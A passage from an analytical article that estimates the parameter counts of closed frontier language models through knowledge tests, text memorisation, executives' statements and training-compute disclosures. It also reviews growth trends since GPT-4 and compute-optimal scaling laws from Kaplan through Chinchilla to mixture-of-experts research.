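The corrected figure is no more trustworthy than the original. The corrected line fits the open-weight models less well, explaining 82% of the variation in their scores instead of 92%. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about one trillion parameters, the original line gave an estimate of 3.1 trillion and the corrected line gave 0.7 trillion. The two researchers presented 1.5 trillion only to show how much the answer depends on the method, not as GPT-5.5's likely size.

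Li agreed, and tried more combinations of penalties, scoring rules and reference models. These gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that it would not be honest to give a single figure when the estimates varied so much, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised version of the study removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open-weight models. Its line is approximately:

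score ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with one trillion parameters should score about 72%, and one with ten trillion about 88%. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters. The table shows some of the revised estimates.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
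| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The ranges for the largest models should be even wider, because Li fitted the top of the line to only two known sizes of one trillion parameters or more, those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 series. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out later and could be used to extend the line. Li gives no estimates for the Gemini 3 models because Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used to set the difficulty levels, which inflated its score.

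The method also underestimates the size of cautious models, as the implausibly low figure for Opus 4.8 shows. The test doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that says it doesn't know scores the same as one that answers wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions at the fifth level, while its successor Sonnet 4 refused 85% and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Each percentage point changes the estimated size by about 16%, so on Li's line that gap would make Sonnet 4 less than a twentieth the size of 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

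Two of Li's other findings are more robust. First, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in the score, compared with 41% for active parameters, so the method is a useful complement to price and speed. Second, open-weight models of a given size have not become noticeably better at these questions since late 2023, though they have improved a great deal at reasoning. Estimates based on general ability would therefore mistake better training for larger size, a problem that estimates based on obscure facts mostly avoid.

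The revised line also puts GPT-4, which scored 68.6%, at about 0.6 trillion parameters, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 2 trillion. That is a third of the leaked figure, so either the leak is too high or the method underestimates GPT-4's size by a factor of about three. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which corresponds to about 0.4 trillion parameters, or nearly two thirds of GPT-4's size, compared with Erdil's estimate of an eighth. The higher ratio would make sense if OpenAI cut active parameters sharply and total parameters much less, but the margins of error are just wide enough to allow Erdil's ratio too.

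### Memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures what models have stored, but with famous texts instead of obscure facts. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. They appear many times in the training data of nearly every large model, so differences in how well models have memorized them should mostly reflect size.

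Nikolić gave each model short fragments of these texts and asked for the next word, using 100 random fragments from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Nikolić worded each question five ways and counted a success if any of the five answers was right. Including four obscure texts used for comparison, each model received 123,000 requests.

A statistical method then combined each model's hundreds of accuracy figures into the one number that best separates the models. For 19 dense open-weight models, this number tracked size closely. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

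Mixtures of experts look smaller than they are on this test. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but the curve for dense models gives it 198 billion. Nikolić therefore reports only lower bounds for models that might be mixtures of experts. Each bound is half the size given by the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is larger. For 16 open-weight mixtures of experts, all the bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

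Nikolić applied the method to 21 closed models, including the following.

| Model | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 104 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
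| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |

If the bounds for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are as far below the true sizes as those for the open-weight models were, Opus has between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters and GPT-5.4 has between 0.13 and 1 trillion. Li's revised estimates are 1.6 trillion for Opus, which is well inside its range, and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, which is just above its range.

The equal bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 can't show whether OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, though Nikolić takes them as a sign that it has. When the bound comes from the comparison with dense models, it can only be the size of one of those 19 models, so models of very different sizes can get the same bound. Four open-weight models with true sizes from 397 billion to a trillion parameters also got a bound of 111 billion. OpenAI could have more than doubled its models' size between GPT-4.1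 and GPT-5.4 without changing the bound.

The apparent fourfold growth from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash has a similar problem, though the underlying estimates also rise about fourfold, from 144 billion to 638 billion parameters. Nikolić suggests that Google may have increased the total size or the number of parameters active for each token.

The two knowledge tests can also differ on whether a newer model is larger or smaller than its predecessor. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's lower bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while the score on Li's questions falls by 7 points, which corresponds to a model just over a third the size. Refusals probably explain the difference, since a model is more likely to refuse a question about a stranger than a request to continue a line of *Hamlet*.

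The memorisation test works only if the user can turn off a model's extended reasoning, which could otherwise help it reconstruct a passage. That excludes Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. The study also doesn't cover the largest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos.

### Statements by company leaders

Elon Musk has been more willing than other company leaders to talk about model size. His remark about Grok 5 implied that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have about 3 trillion parameters each. Li estimates 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both estimates are about a third lower than Musk's figure, well within the method's margin of error. They are also close to each other, which fits Musk's statement that the two models share a base.

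Li estimates that the later Grok 4.20 has 0.7 trillion parameters, close to the half-trillion implied by xAI's comparison of Grok V9-Medium with the model it was selling in mid-2026. The agreement supports both xAI's statements and Li's method, though it rests on very few models.

A company leader's claims about a competitor's model, such as Musk's about Claude, are much weaker evidence. Musk has no direct access to Anthropic's models and has a commercial interest in making his own look efficient by comparison. Engineers who change companies may bring accurate information with them, but an outsider can't tell it from a guess.

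### Training compute

Anthropic has provided a different kind of limit by disclosing that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that some of the models used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The company therefore has no obvious regulatory reason to understate its compute.

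To turn this into a parameter count, one has to assume how much text the model trained on. Suppose it was 120 tokens for each active parameter. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with N active parameters needs:

6 × N × 120N = 720N² FLOP

Setting this equal to 10²⁶ gives N ≈ 3.7 × 10¹¹, or 0.37 trillion active parameters, and about 45 trillion training tokens. If the model is a mixture of experts with a sparsity of 8, it has about 3 trillion parameters in total. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

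| Tokens per active parameter | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (dense) | 0.91 trillion | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 60 | 8 | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 120 | 8 | 0.37 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 45 trillion |
| 240 | 30 | 0.26 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 63 trillion |

The three mixtures of experts differ only twofold in active parameters, but their total parameters range from 3.0 to 7.9 trillion. The compute limit therefore constrains the active count fairly well but the total only weakly.

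The true figures are probably lower for most of these models. The 10²⁶ FLOP includes post-training. If post-training used half of it, the estimate for the model with 120 tokens per parameter and a sparsity of 8 would fall to 0.26 trillion active and 2.1 trillion total parameters. Anthropic may also have overtrained its models, which would lower the estimates further.

The disclosure led Nesov to lower his estimates. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and had about 650 billion active parameters. In his reply to backslashN, he lowers the active parameter count to about 450 billion. Training a model of that size on 60 tokens per parameter would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the sparsity of 8 he assumes, it would have about 3.6 trillion total parameters, which is more than twice Li's figure for Opus 4.6 but within Li's range.

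Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may be exceptions to the limit. When he estimated that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, he assumed more than four times as much compute as he now assumes for Fable 5. With the lower figure, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives 0.65 trillion active parameters at 120 tokens per active parameter, or 0.91 trillion at 60. At a sparsity of 8, the model would have between 5 and 7 trillion parameters in total.

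The calculation that once gave 10 trillion parameters now gives a smaller number. Li's revised estimate for Fable is lower still, at 3.5 trillion, although its range extends to 11 trillion. Ten trillion is still possible with a sparser design, and Nesov's original figure also relied on how large a model the available chips could hold in memory.

### Growth since GPT-4

The estimated growth rate of the largest models since March 2023 depends heavily on which 2026 size estimate is used. The table covers the three years and four months from GPT-4, with a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, to July 2026.

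| Model in 2026 | Total parameters | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, corrected first version of Li's study | 1.5 trillion | −5% | – |
| Kimi K3, published | 2.8 trillion | 14% | 5.2 years |
| GPT-5.5, Li's revised estimate | 4.7 trillion | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Mythos, Nesov's estimate | 10 trillion | 67% | 16 months |

If the undisclosed models have 1.5 trillion parameters, model size has declined slightly. At 2.8 trillion, it has grown slowly enough to look nearly flat on most charts, though faster than Omdia's 5% a year. At 10 trillion, it has kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when it increased by about 130% a year. All of these rates are far below the growth rate before GPT-3.

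The decline can apply only to OpenAI's models or to closed models in general. If the leaked figure for GPT-4 is right, the largest model in the world has not shrunk, because Kimi K3, whose size is public, is larger. The record has grown as slowly as 14% a year only if no closed model is much larger than K3. That could be true, since the ranges for GPT-5.5 and Fable both include K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. But Li's central estimates for both models are higher, as is the estimate for Fable based on training compute. Growth between 14% and 67% a year therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

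GPT-4's size, the starting point for these growth rates, is also uncertain. If it had one trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, growth to 1.5, 2.8 and 10 trillion becomes 13%, 36% and 100% a year, respectively, and even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.5 no longer implies a decline.

One way to avoid this problem is to estimate the size of both models with the same method. On Li's revised scale, GPT-4 has about 0.6 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, an increase of more than sevenfold in about three years, or a doubling roughly every 13 months. If the errors for the two models are independent, the 90% range for the increase runs from about 1.5-fold to 40-fold. This comparison probably exaggerates growth. GPT-4 is older than all the dated models that Li used to check whether knowledge per parameter had changed over time, and it may have trained on too little text to fill its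 capacity with facts. The result also depends on the scoring rule, as the first version of the study showed.

The trend in active parameters differs from the trend in total parameters. The table shows growth from four earlier models to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Three of the earlier models are open-weight, and Meta shared the fourth, OPT-175B, with researchers on request.

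| Starting model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Growth in total per year | Growth in active per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 94% | −12% |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 163% | −49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 147% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 180% | 225% |

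Total parameters in open-weight models have grown quickly from any of these starting points. Active parameters fell when developers moved from dense models to mixtures of experts, but have risen steeply since 2025. They halved each year if the trend starts with Llama 3.1, but nearly doubled each year if it starts five months later with DeepSeek-V3.

For closed models, the best evidence on active parameters is Anthropic's compute figure. If GPT-4 used 225 billion parameters per token, and a Claude model at the 10²⁶ FLOP limit uses 370 to 530 billion, active parameters have grown by 16% to 29% a year. Most of the 2026 Claude models are below that limit, so growth from GPT-4 to those models has probably been slower. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so most Claude models released three years later used less than five times as much compute. Growth to the larger exceptions, such as Mythos,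 may have been considerably faster.

These few points can't show whether growth has been linear or exponential. Suppose the largest model grew from 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023 to 10 trillion in July 2026. Halfway through, in November 2024, it would have had 5.9 trillion with linear growth and 4.2 trillion with exponential growth. That 40% difference is far smaller than the threefold margin of error on any one of Li's estimates. If the end point is 2.8 trillion instead, the halfway figures are 2.3 and 2.2 trillion, so close that even a published count for each year might not show which kind of growth occurred.

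Waiting would help distinguish linear from exponential growth only if growth is fast. On the path to 10 trillion parameters, linear growth would give 18 trillion in November 2029, and exponential growth would give 56 trillion. This threefold difference is about as large as the error in a single estimate today.

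## What size is best for a given training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a dense model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens. With 10²¹ FLOP, a 1-billion-parameter model can train on 167 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 billion. If the model is too small, it lacks the capacity to learn everything in its text, and if it is too large, it trains on too little text to set its parameters well. The compute-optimal size is the parameter count that gives the lowest pretraining loss for the budget.

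DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's 2020 scaling law explains much of the pause in dense model growth after 2021, but it would not by itself explain a long pause.

### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens per run. The team then worked out which size gave the lowest loss at each level of compute.

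"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, and the number of training tokens as the 0.27 power. With ten times the compute, the best model has 5.4 times the parameters but trains on only 1.9 times the tokens. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model almost to its final loss, this reached the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

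According to Kaplan and colleagues, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. They also noted that a smaller model would be useful to anyone who counted the cost of running it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that its law had to fail at some point, because the law called for increasing the training text too slowly to keep achieving the losses it predicted. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Microsoft and NVIDIA used almost exactly that much compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters.

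### The Chinchilla experiments

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as the 0.50 power of compute.
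- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, and the lowest point of the valley moved up as the 0.49 power of compute.
- They fitted a formula for loss to all the runs together, which gave a power of 0.46.

All three results are close to a square root, so parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By the first method, a 1-billion-parameter model is the best choice for a budget that trains it on 20.2 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model for one that trains it on 205 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter in both cases. The exponent stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 when the team repeated the work on other web text and on computer code. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found about 20 tokens per parameter to be nearly optimal on the Pile, another collection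 of text.

With that ratio, the best size follows from the compute rule. Writing N for parameters and D for tokens, and setting D = 20N:

compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(compute / 120)

DeepMind had spent about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP training Gopher, its model with 280 billion parameters. Dividing that budget by 120 gives 4.8 × 10²¹, whose square root is about 70 billion. A model with 70 billion parameters could be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with that many parameters and tokens to test the prediction.

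Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, with less than a seventh of the parameters. In a smaller comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues used 10²¹ FLOP to train each of two models, one close to the 4.7 billion parameters given by the 2020 law and one close to the 2.9 billion given by their own law, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

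### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the fixed length of the earlier runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, gradually over a run. A model halfway through a long run still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Reading losses partway through therefore made short training look worse than it was. Most of OpenAI's models were also very small, many below 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that trends in small models don't continue in a straight line as models grow.

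Later work supports the point about small models more than the one about learning rates. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets. They then removed the difference by correcting the amount of computation counted for the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up, and optimizer settings that should have changed with model size. They found that careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential.

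A learning-rate warm-up that is harmless for a large model can distort the results for a small one. OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps of a run, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after 1 billion tokens, before the warm-up ends.

How the researchers counted parameters also mattered, because leaving out the token table makes size appear to grow much faster. In one of OpenAI's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, the table holds about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the model only 0.4 million. In one of the largest, the table is about a sixth the size of the rest. From the small model to the large one, the full parameter count grows about 230-fold, but the count without the table grows 3,400-fold.

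*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested how much of the gap this could explain. It used Chinchilla's own loss formula to simulate 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, and counted their parameters without the embedding table. The best size then grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.73. So the 2020 measurements are compatible with Chinchilla, and the mistake was to extend a trend from small models to very large ones.

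### The corrected Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third method is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. At the best size, exchanging 1% of the tokens for 1% more parameters leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when the second term times 0.34 equals the third term times 0.28. The best size then grows as compute to the power 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.45.

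With these constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has only 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's paper gives 40 billion parameters for this method and 67 billion for the first. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) explained the discrepancies by reconstructing the data from DeepMind's charts and repeating the fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants were rounded enough to bias the predictions. The reported margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

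The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) gives its exponent for data as 0.37 instead of 0.28. If the exponent for parameters stays near 0.34, the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.52. The correction strengthened the square-root rule and removed apparent evidence that large models should be even smaller.

### How much more slowly the best size grows

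When compute rises tenfold, the best model size rises 5.4-fold under the 2020 law and 3.2-fold under Chinchilla's, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. The table extends the 2020 law from its value of 4.7 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP and uses 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 law | Tokens, 2020 law | Parameters, Chinchilla | Tokens, Chinchilla |
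|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 10²³ | 135 billion | 0.12 trillion | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 3.9 trillion | 0.43 trillion | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 112 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |

For GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2020 law gives an optimal size of 6.5 trillion parameters for a dense model, and Chinchilla's gives about 410 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a trillion-parameter dense model was unlikely to be the best choice for training budgets below 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less compute than that, so few of them would have justified a trillion active parameters even by this rule.

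### The cost of serving users

Both laws minimise the cost of training alone. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, first presented in 2023, add the cost of serving users, which was Erdil's main explanation for the smaller models after GPT-4. They fix the quality of the model, as measured by its loss, and look for the size that minimises:

6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed for users

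In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same quality with more training, and this reduces total compute by 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17%. The smaller model uses 12 billion fewer operations per token, or 2.4 × 10²² fewer over its lifetime, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²². The smaller model therefore uses less compute overall once it has processed more than roughly 600 billion tokens.

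The more text a model is expected to process after training, the smaller its best size. If a 30-billion-parameter model would process 10 trillion tokens in use, the model that matches its performance with the least total compute has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much text. This reduces the total compute for training and use by 28%. If a model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the compute-optimal size is still close to the best.

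The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in operations, because chips may use only 1% of their capacity when generating text one token at a time, compared with about 50% in training. Sardana and colleagues calculate that, for a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens, choosing the compute-optimal size wastes just 1.3% of the operations but costs 36% more than the cheapest choice.

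These figures depend on the Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and on the developer's ability to predict demand before training starts. They also depend on the assumption that a small model keeps improving when trained on far more text than usual. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, though only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predicts, so the formula somewhat overstates the benefit of overtraining.

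The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is less than a third of the compute-optimal size for its training budget. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes as more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. The training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for that budget has √(6.3 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 230 billion parameters and is trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The larger model would have had a somewhat lower loss, but would have needed more than three times as much computation for every token it processed.

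The smaller Llama 3 is a more extreme case. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same training compute would have suited a model of about 77 billion parameters, nearly ten times as large.

### What sparsity changes

The laws above describe dense models. Abnar and colleagues found that in a mixture of experts, greater sparsity raises the best total parameter count for a given compute budget, lowers the best active count and reduces the loss a developer can reach. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own training runs at each of five compute budgets.

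*SMELT* (2026) accounts for this with a loss formula like Chinchilla's, in which the penalty for limited capacity shrinks when the model does more computation per token, and also when it stores more parameters for the same computation. A sparser model's extra stored parameters already reduce that penalty, so the developer can use fewer active parameters and train on more text. For the same training compute, halving the active parameters allows twice as many tokens, which quadruples the number of tokens per active parameter.

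The table compares several models with the best dense model for the same training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Best dense size | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 229 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion | 214 | 214 |
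| Kimi K2 | 158 billion | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 144 billion | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 284 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 673 | 21 |

V4 Pro has about a sixth as many active parameters as the best dense model for the same training budget, and nearly six times as many in total. Its ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter is close to Chinchilla's, but probably by coincidence, since V4 Flash, from the same family, has a ratio of 113. The low active counts can't be attributed to sparsity alone, because developers want models that are cheap to run whatever the design.

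*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) found that loss changes little near the best ratio of total to active parameters at every compute budget it tested. Developers can therefore choose how sparse to make a model based on memory or serving costs, and models with similar training compute may have very different total sizes.

### Whether the best ratio changes with scale

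If the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, model size should grow more slowly than the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected something like this because their estimates of the best size curved slightly downwards at high compute. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of large models.

The main evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with budget is Farseer, a loss formula from the Chinese company StepFun and its collaborators. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted it to about 1,000 models, trained over roughly 3 million GPU-hours. Chinchilla's formula adds separate penalties for size and data, while Farseer lets the benefit of more data depend on the model's size. On larger runs left out of the fit, including a 25-billion-parameter model, Farseer's average error was 0.5%, against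 2.7% for Chinchilla's formula. The team concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is right only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP and that the best ratio rises steadily above that range.

They cite Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as support, since both trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence, because Meta chose small models for its LLaMA series partly to make them cheap to run. Their ratios therefore don't show which ratio Meta thought best for training alone.

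Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the Farseer runs. Liu and Gore found that the best size grows as the square root of compute, which implies a constant ratio. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues directly measured how loss responds to size and data in 404 of the runs, and found that the best ratio falls roughly as compute to the power −0.14. Their own formula, fitted to 134 separate runs at Meta, implies a slight rise. They concluded that whether the ratio rises or falls with compute depends on the dataset and the model design.

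Many experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. If every model in a study trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and many combinations of constants in the scaling law fit the results equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for whether a study covers enough different ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the test, but the original Chinchilla design passed.

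The dispute has a limited effect on model size, because size changes only with the square root of the ratio. Suppose the best ratio is 20 at 10²¹ FLOP. By 10²⁵ FLOP, it would fall to 5.5 on the trend that Videau and colleagues measured, or rise to 39 on the trend implied by Meta's runs. The best dense model would then have 550 billion parameters on the falling trend, 206 billion on the rising trend, and 289 billion if the ratio stayed at 20. All three are far below the 3.9 trillion that the 2020 law gives.

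### How much of the pause this explains

Developers who followed the 2020 law had built models that were too large for their compute budgets. The best size for GPT-3's budget was 51 billion parameters, less than a third of its actual 175 billion. A model with 175 billion parameters needed about 12 times as much compute to be the best choice. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, an increase of that size takes a year and a half. Megatron-Turing NLG was even further from the optimum. A dense model with its 530 billion parameters needs 39 times the compute that Microsoft and NVIDIA used, or 2.3 years of growth at the same rate. Correcting the mismatch between model size and compute could therefore have been enough to keep the largest dense models at or below their 2021 size until early 2024.

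As Erdil points out, developers could shrink oversized models to the best size only once, so this correction could not have held model sizes down indefinitely. After it, the best size grows with compute again, though more slowly than before. With compute rising fivefold a year, the best size doubles about every 10 months under Chinchilla's rule, compared with every 7 months under the 2020 law. Both rates are far faster than the 5% a year that Omdia estimated.

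Overtraining can extend the pause. Going from 20 to 214 tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B, reduces the model size for a given budget by a factor of 3.3, which cancels about another year and a half of compute growth. Together, the two changes could have kept dense models below 530 billion parameters until about the middle of 2025. Developers can raise the ratio again, but they would have to raise it fivefold every year to keep the size constant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they would need to go from 15 trillion training tokens to 75 trillion in the first year and 375 trillion in the second, and they would soon run short of text.

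This explanation works for dense models and for active parameters, but not for the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Scaling studies find that a sparser model with more total parameters reaches a lower loss for the same training compute. So if published totals stayed near one to two trillion until 2025, the reason must be something other than the best use of training compute, such as the memory needed to hold all the experts.

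## Whether larger models still bring gains

People who say that scaling has stopped working may mean that each added parameter lowers a model's loss by less than the one before, that loss no longer falls as the scaling laws predict, or that a lower loss no longer makes a model more useful. Diminishing returns are certain because the scaling laws predict them. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show no sign of a floor. Lower loss still goes with greater ability, though in 2024 and 2025 developers gained more by training models to reason.

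### Diminishing returns in the loss formula

In DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, a model's limited size adds 406.4 / N^0.34 to its predicted loss, where N is the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Size penalty | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.061 | – |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 17.5 trillion | 0.013 | 0.015 |

Every tenfold increase in size removes about 54% of the remaining penalty, because 10^0.34 is about 2.19. The gain from each added parameter shrinks much faster, so an extra billion parameters lowers the loss about 22 times as much in a 175-billion-parameter model as in a 1.75-trillion-parameter one. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues barely change the table, giving penalties of 0.059, 0.027 and 0.012.

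Each equal reduction in loss therefore requires multiplying model size by a larger factor. Reducing loss by 0.02 from that of a 175-billion-parameter model requires about 560 billion parameters. Reducing it by another 0.02 requires about 4 trillion, seven times as many. A third reduction of 0.02 would require roughly 20 quadrillion, because it would eliminate nearly all of the remaining penalty.

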